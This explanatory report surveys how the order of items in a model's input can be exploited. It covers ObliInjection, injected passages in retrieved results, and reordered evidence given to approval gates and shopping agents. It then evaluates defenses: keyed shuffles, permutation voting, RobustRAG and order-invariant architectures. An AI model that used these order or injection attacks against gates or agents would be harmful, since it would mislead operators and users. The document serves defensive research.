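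Some earlier attacks also succeeded without taking order into account, but they placed several malicious passages in the input, often a majority of it, so some were likely to be in an effective position whatever the order. ObliInjection gets a similar result from a single item, but tuning the item's text requires access to a model's weights. For closed models, ObliInjection tuned the text on several open models at once, and the text remained highly effective on GPT-4o.

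The method assumes that the text is already in the model's input, so in a search system the text would still have to get past the retriever and any reranker. A tool that summarizes all of a product's reviews has no such barrier because it reads every review, including the attacker's.

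## Do shuffling and voting over several orders work as defenses?

Shuffling does little against injected text like ObliInjection's, which works from almost any position. An adversary who can only change the order loses all control if the system discards that order and picks its own. But the system's order can also lead to a bad answer. Defenses differ in how they pick the new order and how many orders they try.

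### Replacing the submitted order

The simplest defense is a canonical sort, which arranges the items by a fixed rule, such as alphabetically or by date. Every submitted order of the same items then produces the same input, so reordering them can't change the answer. However, if the sorted order produces a bad answer, it will do so every time. The rule is also predictable, so someone who can choose an item's name may be able to put it first, as happened by accident with the capitalized tool names in Agent Security Bench.

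A random shuffle draws a new order for each request, so names no longer affect the order and a bad order comes up only by chance. But an adversary who can resubmit the same request gets a new order each time. If 20% of orders lead a gate to approve an action, ten submissions have an 89% chance of at least one approval.

Bounite and Iklassov propose a keyed shuffle, which prevents this. The gate's operator generates a secret key once and keeps it. When a request arrives, the software writes out its content in a standard form that doesn't depend on the submitted order, and combines this with the secret key to produce a key for that request. It then runs each item and the request's key through HMAC-SHA256, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and sorts the items by these outputs. The resulting order looks random but is always the same for the same content, so reordering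 or resubmitting the request doesn't change it. Bounite and Iklassov acknowledge that a requester who can also edit the content can still get a new order by changing a comma.

A keyed shuffle changes who picks the order, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to order. In Agent Security Bench, switching keys changed 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on average, about as many as switching hash seeds did.

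Permutation voting means asking the model about several orders of the same items and combining the answers. If the orders come from secret keys, the submitted order again has no influence. Voting can also reveal that an answer depends on order, which a single shuffle can't.

### How the votes add up

Suppose that in some case a share q of all orders leads to the bad answer and the rest lead to the good one, and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. An adversary who controls the order and can search for long enough succeeds whenever q is above zero. A canonical sort gives the bad answer either always or never. One random or keyed shuffle gives it with probability q. If the system takes the majority answer over K random orders, where K is odd, the probability is

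$$P(\text{bad})=\sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\,q^{j}(1-q)^{K-j}$$

For q = 0.2 and K = 5, the chance of exactly three bad answers is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%. Four or five bad answers add another 0.7%, for a total of about 6%.

The system can also make a decision only when all the answers agree. With three orders, the chance of a bad decision is then q³ and the chance of a good one is (1 − q)³.

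| Share of bad orders | Bad answer, majority of 5 | Bad answer, majority of 25 | Three agree on the bad answer | Three agree on the good answer | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 72.9% | 27.0% |
| 20% | 5.8% | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 72.0% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% | 21.6% | 6.4% | 72.0% |

As the number of orders in the vote (K) grows, the chance of a bad answer tends to 0 if the share of orders that lead to it (q) is below one half, and to 1 if the share is above. Voting therefore works well against rare harmful orders that an attacker has to search for. It makes matters worse when most orders lead to the bad answer, as they would with an injected text that works from almost any position.

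Requiring every answer to agree protects better than a majority vote, but the system decides fewer cases. With q = 0.2, a single shuffle gives the good answer 80% of the time, while three shuffles all give it 51% of the time. When all three must agree, only about 1.5% of the system's decisions are bad.

The average of q over many cases doesn't show how much voting will help. If q is 0.2 in every case, five votes cut bad answers from 20% to 6%. If the model is instead wrong under every order in a fifth of the cases and never wrong in the others, the average is still 0.2, but voting changes nothing. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a simple upper bound for the error of a majority vote, e<sup>−2K(1/2 − q)²</sup>, and warn that it assumes independent errors. Runs of the same model on the same items tend to make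 the same errors. The bound is also loose. For q = 0.2 and K = 5, it is 41%, compared with the exact value of 6%.

### Rotating the options

If a model simply favors certain positions, a system can cancel the bias without trying all n! orders of n options. Suppose the model would give option i the probability p<sub>i</sub> without any bias, and that position ℓ adds a fixed amount δ<sub>ℓ</sub>. The additions sum to zero, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. Now move the options around in a circle, so that each option occupies each position once. The average probability of option i is

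$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\left(p_i+\delta_\ell\right)=p_i$$

For example, suppose the unbiased probabilities of A, B and C are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first, second and third positions add 20, −5 and −15 percentage points.

| Order shown | A | B | C | Most likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 70% | 25% | 5% | A |
| C, A, B | 45% | 15% | 40% | A |
| B, C, A | 35% | 50% | 15% | B |
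| Average | 50% | 30% | 20% | A |

An adversary who wanted B could get it with the third order, but averaging over the orders restores the unbiased probabilities. *BayesBench* (2026), which measures how a model's beliefs change as evidence accumulates, uses this method with five outcomes and needs five calls instead of 120. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) had already rotated the answers to exam questions because this takes fewer calls than trying every order. Other sets of n orders worked about as well, provided each option appeared once in each position.

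Rotation cancels only a fixed preference for positions. It keeps most neighboring options together (B directly follows A in two of the three orders above), so it may not cancel effects that depend on how the other options are arranged, such as LLaVA's switch from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny. For the same reason, a model that gives the same answer in every rotation may change it in another order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out that the flip rate over rotations is a lower bound on the flip rate over all orders.

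The starting order also matters for security. If the software rotates the list as received, an adversary who controls the order of five options can still choose among 5!/5 = 24 circular arrangements. Putting the list in a canonical or keyed order before rotating it removes that choice.

### Seven models as gates

Bounite and Iklassov tested voting on seven models acting as gates, using the 98 proposed actions from their study of evidence order. For six of the models, 71% to 86% of the actions they had not allowed under the standard order were approved under at least one random order. For the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, two of six such actions were approved.

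To simulate voting, they drew two separate sets of recorded answers for each action, all given under random orders, and combined each set into one decision. They counted a contradiction if both sets produced a decision and the two differed. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, compares the decision under one fixed standard order with the decision under most random orders.

| Model | Contradictions, one order | Contradictions / no decision, majority of three | Contradictions / no decision, all three must agree | Standard order differs from most random orders |
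|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 5% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 3% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 4% / 1% | 0% / 11% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 17% / 1% | 1% / 38% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 28% / 1% | 1% / 57% | 26% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 28% / 1% | 2% / 57% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 28% / 10% | 1% / 65% | 16% |

Requiring three answers to agree reduced contradictions from 3–47% to 0–2%. This took three model calls instead of one, and the gate made no decision on 5–65% of the actions, which it refers to a person or denies. With the least stable model, a company with 1,000 requests a day would have to review or refuse about 650 of them. Requiring five answers to agree left no contradictions for the five models with enough data, but with two of those models the gate made no decision on 80% of the actions.

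The two kinds of failure are related. If three answers are each "allow" or "block" and they don't all agree, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the rate of missing decisions must be 1.5 times the rate at which two single answers disagree. Gemma-3-27B's rates, 38% and 26%, are close to this ratio. The ratio is somewhat lower when a model also uses the third decision, "ask the user". An operator could use this rule to estimate how many decisions will be missing from pairs of test calls before deploying such a gate.

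A majority vote of three was enough for the three most stable models, which had 2% to 5% contradictions and almost no missing decisions. For the other four models, 17% to 28% of the actions still received contradictory decisions.

A canonical sort needs only one call, and with it a deterministic model would always give the same decision on the same request. For the three most stable models, the standard order also led to the usual decision at least 94% of the time, so sorting gives most of the benefit of voting with one call instead of three. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, however, the standard order led to an unusual decision for nearly half the actions, and a gate that made only one call could not have detected this.

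Bounite and Iklassov also ran the gate with Llama-3.1-8B, submitting each of 98 actions in two random orders. When three keyed orders had to agree, the gate gave the same result for both submissions of every action, while the model on its own decided differently on 41. Results with a second set of keys contradicted those with the first on three actions. The keys therefore removed the requester's influence, but the outcome still depended slightly on which keys the operator had drawn.

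These tests measured only consistency, because nobody had established which actions the gates should have allowed. A gate that approved everything would score perfectly.

### Combining whole rankings

Voting is simple when each answer is a single choice, but harder when a reranker returns a whole list. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called permutation self-consistency. They shuffle the input 20 times and have the model rank the items each time. A program then looks for the Kemeny ranking, which disagrees with the 20 outputs on the fewest pairs of items.

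Suppose three runs return A-B-C, B-A-C and A-C-B. The ranking A-B-C differs from the second run in the order of A and B and from the third in the order of B and C, for a total of two differences. B-A-C and A-C-B each have three, so the method returns A-B-C.

When GPT-4 reranked the top 20 passages from a keyword search, the method raised its score from 60.9 to 64.9 on one set of questions and from 57.8 to 62.5 on another (100 is a perfect ranking). Scores improved in 13 of 16 combinations of reranking setup and question set. The method did little for RankVicuna, a reranker trained on shuffled lists, and slightly lowered its score in two of four tests. Five shuffles gave about two-thirds of the gain from 20 shuffles. Making the model's word choices more random instead had almost no effect on quality.

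Tang and colleagues prove that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that every output puts some items in the right relative order and that the remaining errors are random. In effect, the model must order each pair correctly more than half the time. If it ranks a misleading passage above a good one in most shuffles, adding shuffles makes the combined ranking more likely to repeat that mistake.

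An adversary may keep some influence over long lists. Rerankers often can't process 100 passages at once, so they work through overlapping groups from the back of the list to the front. Tang and colleagues shuffle within each group, but the submitted order still determines which passages start out together. To remove this influence, a system has to shuffle the whole list first.

Huang and colleagues applied a similar method to newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to pick the most factually reliable of four answers to a question. The method has the model score each answer under seven orders, then combines the answer's average score, its average rank, how often it came first and, with a small weight, whether it expressed uncertainty appropriately.

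| Model | Correct choices, one order | Correct choices, combined orders | Questions gained / lost (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 91.3% | 21 / 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 89.7% | 17 / 7 |

The gain for Claude is too small to rule out chance. Both higher figures combine three complete runs of the method, so they took 21 calls per question instead of seven. In a separate test with a single run, seven orders still improved both models' accuracy, and three orders were enough to give GPT-5.4 most of its gain. Asking repeatedly with the original order did not reliably improve accuracy, which suggests the benefit came from changing the order and not just from asking more often.

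Repeated calls take a lot of compute, and several papers from 2026 describe ways to use fewer. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) estimates how strongly a reranker favors each position regardless of content, then subtracts that preference from its scores. This takes one extra pass through the model, and on the small Qwen3-0.6B it matched or beat permutation self-consistency with ten shuffles. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) found that a reranker trained to resist position bias still benefited from shuffling, but its results peaked with four shuffles on one test set and six on another, compared with six and eight for an ordinary reranker.

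Another way to save calls is to try a few orders first and vote only on lists that look unstable. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (2026) urges caution about this check. Instability in the trial orders appeared to predict instability much better when the evaluation included those same orders than when it used only new ones. Adding trial orders clearly made the check more reliable for only one combination of model and dataset.

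Consistent choices can also be wrong. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model picks the best of several candidate database queries. Combining ordinary shuffles made its choice consistent in 23.0% of cases. Shuffling the candidates in groups and breaking ties separately raised this to 33.2%, but the choice was both consistent and correct in only 22.6% of cases, so about a third of the consistent choices were wrong.

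### Choosing at random among suitable tools

When several options are equally good, a system doesn't need the model to choose between them. Blankenstein and colleagues propose splitting tool selection into two steps. A small model, Qwen3-14B, first lists every tool that can handle the request. Ordinary software then picks one at random.

The test of the first step used 1,000 requests, each with eight tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools the model listed, 99.6% were suitable. The model found 88.6% of all suitable tools and produced exactly the right list for 69% of the requests. Applying both steps to GPT-4.1 mini's choices reduced its position bias from 0.422 to 0.079, where 0 is an even spread. Its preference for particular tools fell from 0.338 to 0.108. Shuffling alone would have removed the position bias but not the preference for particular tools.

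The filter is still a language model that reads a list, so an adversary could try to place a competing tool where the filter overlooks it. This would matter most when few tools are suitable. With two suitable tools, the filter found both for 54% of requests, and when it missed one, the other received every call.

Random choice is appropriate only when the options are interchangeable. If one hotel costs $50 less than an otherwise identical one, picking at random wastes $50 on about half the bookings. Avoiding this would take a stricter filter that keeps only the best offers, but that filter would have to compare the options, so their order could again affect the result.

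### Reading each passage separately

A system that answers questions from retrieved passages can avoid most order effects by having the model read each passage separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a defense called RobustRAG. For each passage, the model either answers the question or marks the passage as unhelpful, and the software then combines the answers. Since each input contains only one passage, counting the answers gives the same result whatever order the passages are in.

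The method also limits what a malicious passage can do. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for a multiple-choice question, and an attacker can replace one of them. If six of the other nine support answer A and three support B, the attacker can raise B to at most four votes, so A wins whatever the malicious passage contains and wherever it appears. In general, the leading answer is safe if its lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of malicious ones.

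Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and keeps the ones that appear in enough answers. It sorts these keywords alphabetically and asks the model to write a final answer from them. On questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 38% even under attack. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack and offered no guarantee.

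The guarantee that order doesn't matter holds only when the model reads each passage separately. RobustRAG can also group neighboring passages to give the model more context for each answer. The submitted order then determines which passages the model reads together and their order within each group.

Reading passages separately makes it hard to combine facts from them. If one passage says which company built a bridge and another says who founded the company, neither alone reveals who founded the company that built the bridge. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss in a task of writing short biographies. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 out of 100 with ordinary retrieval and 61.2 with RobustRAG.

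Their own method uses separate reading only to decide which passages to trust. The model first answers from each passage alone, and the software drops passages that don't help. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then picks the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked passages. The first model reads the chosen passages together and writes its answer. On the biographies, this method scored 80.1.

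The next table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions about current events when it was given ten passages. In the attack conditions, one of the passages contained an injected instruction.

| Method | No attack | Malicious passage first | Malicious passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Position bias can return in the last step, when the model reads the chosen passages together. With Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy on the same questions was 68% when the malicious passage came first and 60% when it came last. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because Mistral-7B gives more weight to the end of its input.

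The two teams disagree about whether a defense should trust rank. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can manipulate the ranking, so they don't rely on it. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine companies have spent decades learning to resist manipulation, and that ignoring their rankings throws away useful information. Their position is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider who has to compete for a place in a well-defended search engine. But if the attacker runs the search engine or store, or assembles the file of evidence, trusting rank gives the attacker more power.

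A malicious passage's position still matters under Shen and colleagues' method for longer lists, which repeatedly samples two passages at a time from the top 50 and chooses higher-ranked passages more often. In their tests with Mistral-7B, a malicious passage reached the final set 61.4% of the time from first place, 12.3% from 25th and 0.8% from last. This is mostly because of the sampling weights, which alone would lead the 40 draws to include the first passage about 99% of the time and the last about 2% of the time. The system's accuracy was 55.2% with the malicious passage first and 71.8% with it last.

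Reading the passages separately also takes longer, though the calls can run in parallel. With Mistral-7B, the typical time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for 10 passages and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds for 50.

### What a new order can't repair

Shuffling discards the information in an honest ranking. This may do little harm in a short list, as in Cuconasu and colleagues' tests with five search results. It could do more harm in a list of 50, where the last results may be barely relevant. A developer could limit the harm by shuffling only among items of similar estimated relevance, but an adversary who supplies the relevance scores would then control which items are shuffled together.

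A shuffle also can't restore an item that never reached the model. If an adversary orders ten candidates and the system reads and shuffles only the top five, the adversary can still choose any of 252 sets, some of which may be very one-sided. Voting doesn't help either, because every vote uses the same set. To prevent this, the system would have to read all ten candidates or choose its five by a rule the adversary doesn't control.

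Much of what a step-by-step agent reads has a meaningful order. Shuffling the turns of a conversation, for example, could put a correction before the statement it corrects. Bounite and Iklassov therefore limit keyed orders to exchangeable items, such as those in an evidence file. An agent's software can still shuffle each page of search results as it arrives. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a random order would lower the adversary's success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by about 23 points, half of the measured order effect.

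Voting over whole searches takes more computation, since an agent that makes 15 search calls would make 75 for five votes. The agent also can't repeat actions such as sending an email or making a purchase just to compare the results. It could instead search once and vote only on its final decision, using several orders of the documents it collected. This takes less computation and could help an agent that found the right document but gave it too little weight, but it wouldn't help one like Claude Opus 5, whose wrong answers came from not opening that document.

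## Can a model be made indifferent to order?

Shuffling and voting leave the model just as sensitive to order. A developer can also try to reduce that sensitivity by telling the model to ignore order, training it on difficult orders, or changing how it encodes a list. Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, but instructions have had little effect. Changing the encoding can guarantee the same answer for every order, but only under narrow conditions.

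### Telling the model to ignore position

In a variation of the ACES shopping tests, Allouah and colleagues added the sentence "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" to the agent's prompt. They also told the agent to judge products only by features such as price and ratings. In another version, they added that the user was price-sensitive. The table gives the top-row coefficients from September 2025, where 0 would mean that being in the top row gave a product no advantage.

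| Model | Usual prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.250 | 1.039 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.076 | 0.977 | 0.616 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.659 | 0.420 | −0.206 |

After the models were told to ignore position, being in the top row still multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 2.8 for Claude, down from 3.5, and by 2.7 for GPT-4.1, down from 2.9. Allouah and colleagues describe only Gemini's change as statistically significant, but judging by their standard errors, Claude's drop is also too large to be chance, so the instruction probably had a small effect on Claude. GPT-4.1's preference for the left column hardly changed, with a coefficient of 1.167 before the instruction and 1.101 after.

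Giving the agent a clear criterion worked better. When the prompt mentioned price, the models reacted to price three to six times as strongly, so fewer choices were close enough for position to change the outcome. With the usual prompt, moving a product to the top row offset a price increase of about 105% for Claude and 97% for GPT-4.1. With the price-sensitive prompt, it offset an increase of only 11% and 7%. But the price-sensitive prompt also changes what the agent buys, so it suits only users who care mainly about price.

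Usman tested a warning about the source of the evidence on seven open-weight models, which read 45 documents about remote work and made six workplace decisions. The warning stated that an untrusted system had selected and ordered the documents, possibly to favor one viewpoint, and told the model to assess each claim on its merits. Without the warning, switching from office-leaning to remote-leaning documents moved decisions by an average of about 0.6 steps on the three-step scale. The warning reduced this shift by only 0.025 steps, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.281). The shift fell by 0.175 steps in OLMo 3, and the changes in the other six models cancelled out.

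This mainly tests selection, because the two sets contained different documents. It provides little evidence on whether a warning would help against an adversary who only reorders documents. But it does cast doubt on the spring experiment, in which a one-sentence warning seemed to restore most of Llama's original answers.

### Training on hard orders

Developers can also train a model to handle many orders of the same items. The simplest way is to shuffle the items in the training data, but harmful orders may be rare, and a model trained on random orders may seldom see them. PEARL, the project behind the P-Net attack on worked examples, therefore uses P-Net to find difficult orders during training. Chen and colleagues write the goal as

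$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta;\,\Pi_{\phi}\cdot p,\,x,\,y)\right]-\beta L_{\text{ent}}(\phi)$$

Here p is the list of worked examples, x is the new input and y is the correct output. Π<sub>φ</sub> is the order that P-Net proposes, and ℓ measures the language model's error when it reads the examples in that order. Training adjusts P-Net's weights, φ, to make the error larger and the language model's weights, θ, to make it smaller. The last term penalizes P-Net for proposing a blend of several orders instead of a single order, and β sets the size of the penalty.

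The two networks take turns. P-Net first gets several updates to find harder orders for the current language model, and then the language model gets one update on those orders. After training, the developer discards P-Net, so answering a question takes no more computation than before.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others. The table gives average and worst-case scores over all orders of the examples.

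| Worked examples | Ordinary training | Training on shuffled examples | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 48.6 | 62.9 / 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 63.1 / 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 / 30.6 | 57.7 / 31.8 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

Shuffling the training examples hardly changed the worst-case score, while PEARL raised it by 7 to 9 points and the average score by 3 to 6. Chen and colleagues report these gains as increases of 14% to 29% and 6% to 10% over the scores after ordinary training.

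But much of the worst-case improvement came from the model getting better in general. With four examples, the gap between the average and the worst case shrank only from 29.1 to 23.5 points, so an adversary who can choose the order would still do a lot of damage.

PEARL closed much more of the gap in a much simpler test, in which a small model learned from scratch to predict the outputs of linear functions. With five examples, its worst-case error fell from 5.03 to 1.33 and its average error from 1.28 to 0.87. It is unclear whether training a large model this way from the start would work as well on harder tasks.

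### Giving every item the same position

Training can make harmful orders rarer, but it can't rule them out. Ruling them out requires the model's computation to be the same for every order. Order enters that computation through the position codes and the causal mask. In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) changed both in already trained models, using a method they call Set-Based Prompting.

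Suppose the instructions take up positions 1 to 100, followed by two hotel descriptions of 40 and 60 tokens, and then the question. Normally, the first description starts at position 101 and the second at 141. Set-Based Prompting starts both at 101 and the question at 161, just after the longer description ends. It also stops the tokens in each description from drawing on the other description, while the question's tokens can draw on both through a weighted sum. Swapping the hotels then doesn't change any token's position or which tokens it can draw on, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

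The method needs no extra training, but it gives the model a kind of input it was not trained on. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions with models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On common-sense questions, they compared each model's accuracy under the method with two figures for the unmodified model: the share of questions it got right in both the original and the reversed order, and the share it got right in at least one. Accuracy was between these two figures for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. On the MMLU exam questions, the Llama 2 models did about as well as they did with a typical order, or better, while Llama 3 did about as badly as it did with the worst of the 24 orders.

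They also ran tests with ten retrieved documents, one of which contained the answer. They either processed all ten in parallel or split them into two, four or five groups, which removes only part of the order information. Splitting them seemed to work better, but some of the order still matters. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) later found that training a model on inputs in this format recovers much of the lost accuracy.

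Blocking attention between items also makes them harder to compare. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces PINE, a method that lets each item draw on all the others. It also works without retraining. For each item, PINE measures how strongly the model's attention links it to the others before any position codes apply. It then treats the item as the last in the list and puts the most strongly linked items closest to it. The arrangement can differ from item to item, but it depends only on content, so the submitted order has no effect.

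Wang and colleagues tested PINE on a task in which a model picks the better of two answers to a reasoning problem. Llama-3-8B with PINE was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the unmodified model with the answers in random order. An earlier method that blocks attention between items, as Set-Based Prompting does, reached only 56.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. PINE changed average accuracy less on questions with retrieved passages. With PINE, Llama-3-70B scored 1.2 points higher than without it when given ten passages, and 2.0 points lower when given 20.

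PINE is slower because it has to rank the items again throughout the model. Running time roughly doubled for pairs of answers. For 20 passages it rose about eightfold, which is as long as voting over eight orders would take. Wang and colleagues had not optimized their code, so a better version might be faster.

### Four changes in Set-LLM

Set-LLM, by Egressy and Stühmer, combines a similar design with training. It makes four changes to an existing model:

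1. It removes the ordinary position codes.
2. It removes the causal mask from the prompt, so that every token there can draw on every other.
3. It adds new position codes that start from the same number for every item in a set.
4. It adds a new mask that stops different items in the same set from drawing on one another.

After the first two changes, the model can't distinguish one word order from another anywhere in the prompt. The third restores word order within each item, but the model could still mix up words from different items. Suppose one item is "Paris is great" and the other is "London is awful". If "great" and "awful" trade places, each is still the third word of an item, so the model can't distinguish the two versions. The fourth change fixes this by linking each word in an item only to the rest of that item and to the text outside the set.

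Egressy and Stühmer prove that the answer can't depend on the order of the items by following a reordered list through the network. Each token keeps its position number and can draw on the same tokens as before, so the first layer produces the same vectors in a different order. The same is true of each later layer, because it receives the same vectors from the layer before. The answer depends on sums over these vectors, and reordering the vectors doesn't change the sums.

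The changes disrupt what the model learned in its original training, so Set-LLM needs more training to work well. Egressy and Stühmer trained modified and unmodified versions of five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on general instructions and then on each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Gemma 2B. For the worst-case score, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested.

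| Benchmark | Unmodified, average | Unmodified, worst case | Unmodified, vote over all tested orders | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 84.0 | 77.3 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.9 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| SIQA | 74.3 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 |

Set-LLM lost little or no accuracy across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark tested. It matched or beat the unmodified model's average accuracy in 18 of them. In one of the two exceptions, Gemma 7B on CommonsenseQA, it scored 84.9%, compared with 85.5% for the unmodified model. Set-LLM also beat voting in 16 of the 20 combinations, with one run per question instead of up to 24.

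Egressy and Stühmer conclude that no trade-off is necessary, but this goes further than their evidence. They tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, only on multiple-choice questions, and mostly after training on the same benchmark. They suggest using the design for retrieved passages but did not try it. They also used 32-bit numbers to prevent rounding differences between orders, which makes the model slower than it would be with the 16-bit numbers common in practice.

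### Recovering the lost accuracy

Cheng and colleagues applied shared positions to three small models that handle images and text. In most tests, they also blocked attention between items, as Set-Based Prompting does. They then used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, to recover lost accuracy.

The original model was the teacher, and a copy with shared positions was the student. Both read about 1,600 multiple-choice questions in their original order. The researchers trained only small additions to the student's attention layers, until the student's probabilities for the options came close to the teacher's. This training never compared two orders of the same question, so the student's consistency came from the shared positions, and the training only made it more accurate.

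The table shows results for A-OKVQA, a set of 1,145 four-option questions about pictures, when the researchers reordered the options. The first number in each cell is the average accuracy over all 24 orders, and the second is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly in every order.

| Model | Original | Shared positions | Shared positions and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.0 / 54.1 | 70.7 / 70.1 | 70.7 / 69.6 |
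| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.6 / 76.5 | 78.2 / 76.8 | 82.6 / 81.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.6 / 72.6 | 79.0 / 78.1 | 81.2 / 80.7 |

Without training, shared positions lowered Qwen's accuracy so much that the number of questions it answered correctly in every order barely rose. Distillation recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy Qwen lost and nearly all of what InternVL lost. An adversary who could pick the order for each question would gain about 1 point over the average with the distilled models, compared with 8 to 15 points with the originals.

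Cheng and colleagues also changed the order of images, of worked examples, and of a picture and its question. Across all eight tests, distillation scored about 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, even though fine-tuning changed all of the language model's weights. Distillation also scored higher than voting over all orders, by 5.2 points for Qwen and 4.0 for InternVL, but scored 0.5 points lower for LLaVA.

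These averages give equal weight to tests of very different sizes. InternVL's average accuracy rose by 3.5 points over the original model, but nearly all of that gain came from a test with 153 questions about pairs of books. The results for reordered options are more relevant to an agent choosing from a list, and those improved mainly in consistency.

Blocking attention between items did the most harm when the items were a picture and the question about it. InternVL's accuracy on A-OKVQA fell from 77.4% to 53.9%. Letting the picture and the question attend to each other, while still sharing positions, raised accuracy to 71.8%, and distillation brought it to 79.4%. Retrieved passages may need a similar design when the answer depends on combining them, because with blocked attention only the text after the passages can combine their information.

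### What the guarantee covers

All of these designs need someone to declare which items are exchangeable and where each one begins and ends. If a search tool returns ten results as a single block of text and the agent's software passes it on unchanged, the model reads the results in order, like any other text. Marking too many items as exchangeable is also risky, because order matters in some lists, such as the turns of a conversation.

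The order of the words inside an item still matters. If an agent opens a web page that compares ten hotels, the whole page is one item, and the page's owner can choose which hotel comes first. To remove that influence, the software would have to split the page into one item per hotel, which is difficult when the text compares hotels or refers back to earlier entries.

Numbers and labels can make a model sensitive to order again. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the answer options improved accuracy but removed the guarantee that order wouldn't affect the output, because the text of each option then depended on its place in the list. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbers from one benchmark for this reason. Many agents identify their choice by its number in the list, as the text version of ACES required. They would instead need to use product names or identifiers that stay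 the same when the list is reordered.

Rounding can also let order affect a small share of answers. With ordinary 16-bit numbers, Cheng and colleagues' distilled models gave the same answer in every order for an average of 98.2% of questions. An adversary who can test many orders might find some of the exceptions. In a test on LLaVA with shared positions, the researchers removed the remaining differences by always processing the options in an order based on their content. This works like a canonical sort, but it changes only the order of the calculations, not the positions the model assigns to the options.

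An agent's task usually involves many inputs, and a guarantee for one doesn't necessarily cover the rest. But it can carry over, as it would have in Xiao and Yu's search experiment if the software had declared the documents on the first page of results a set. The two versions of each trial differed only in the order of those documents, so an order-invariant model without random variation would have opened the same one in both. Its next input would then have been the same too, and so on until it answered.

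But the adversary can often change more than the order within one input, for example by moving a product from page 2 to page 1 or by delaying a seller's offer. These changes alter the content of each input, so a guarantee about reordering doesn't apply unless the agent's software first collects all the pages or offers into one input.

Even a perfect guarantee of indifference to order ensures only that the model is consistent, so a model that always follows an injected instruction satisfies it. Distillation also copies the teacher's preferences, including any mistakes the teacher makes in the original order.

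None of these papers names a leading deployed model with an order-invariant design. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nearly all state-of-the-art language models used causal attention and position codes. Companies often keep the details of their newest models private, so there may be exceptions they haven't announced. Adding such a design requires control over the model's attention and position codes, which a customer who can only send text to a company's model doesn't have. That customer could still sort, shuffle or vote. Someone running an open-weight model could also try Set-Based Prompting or PINE without retraining it.
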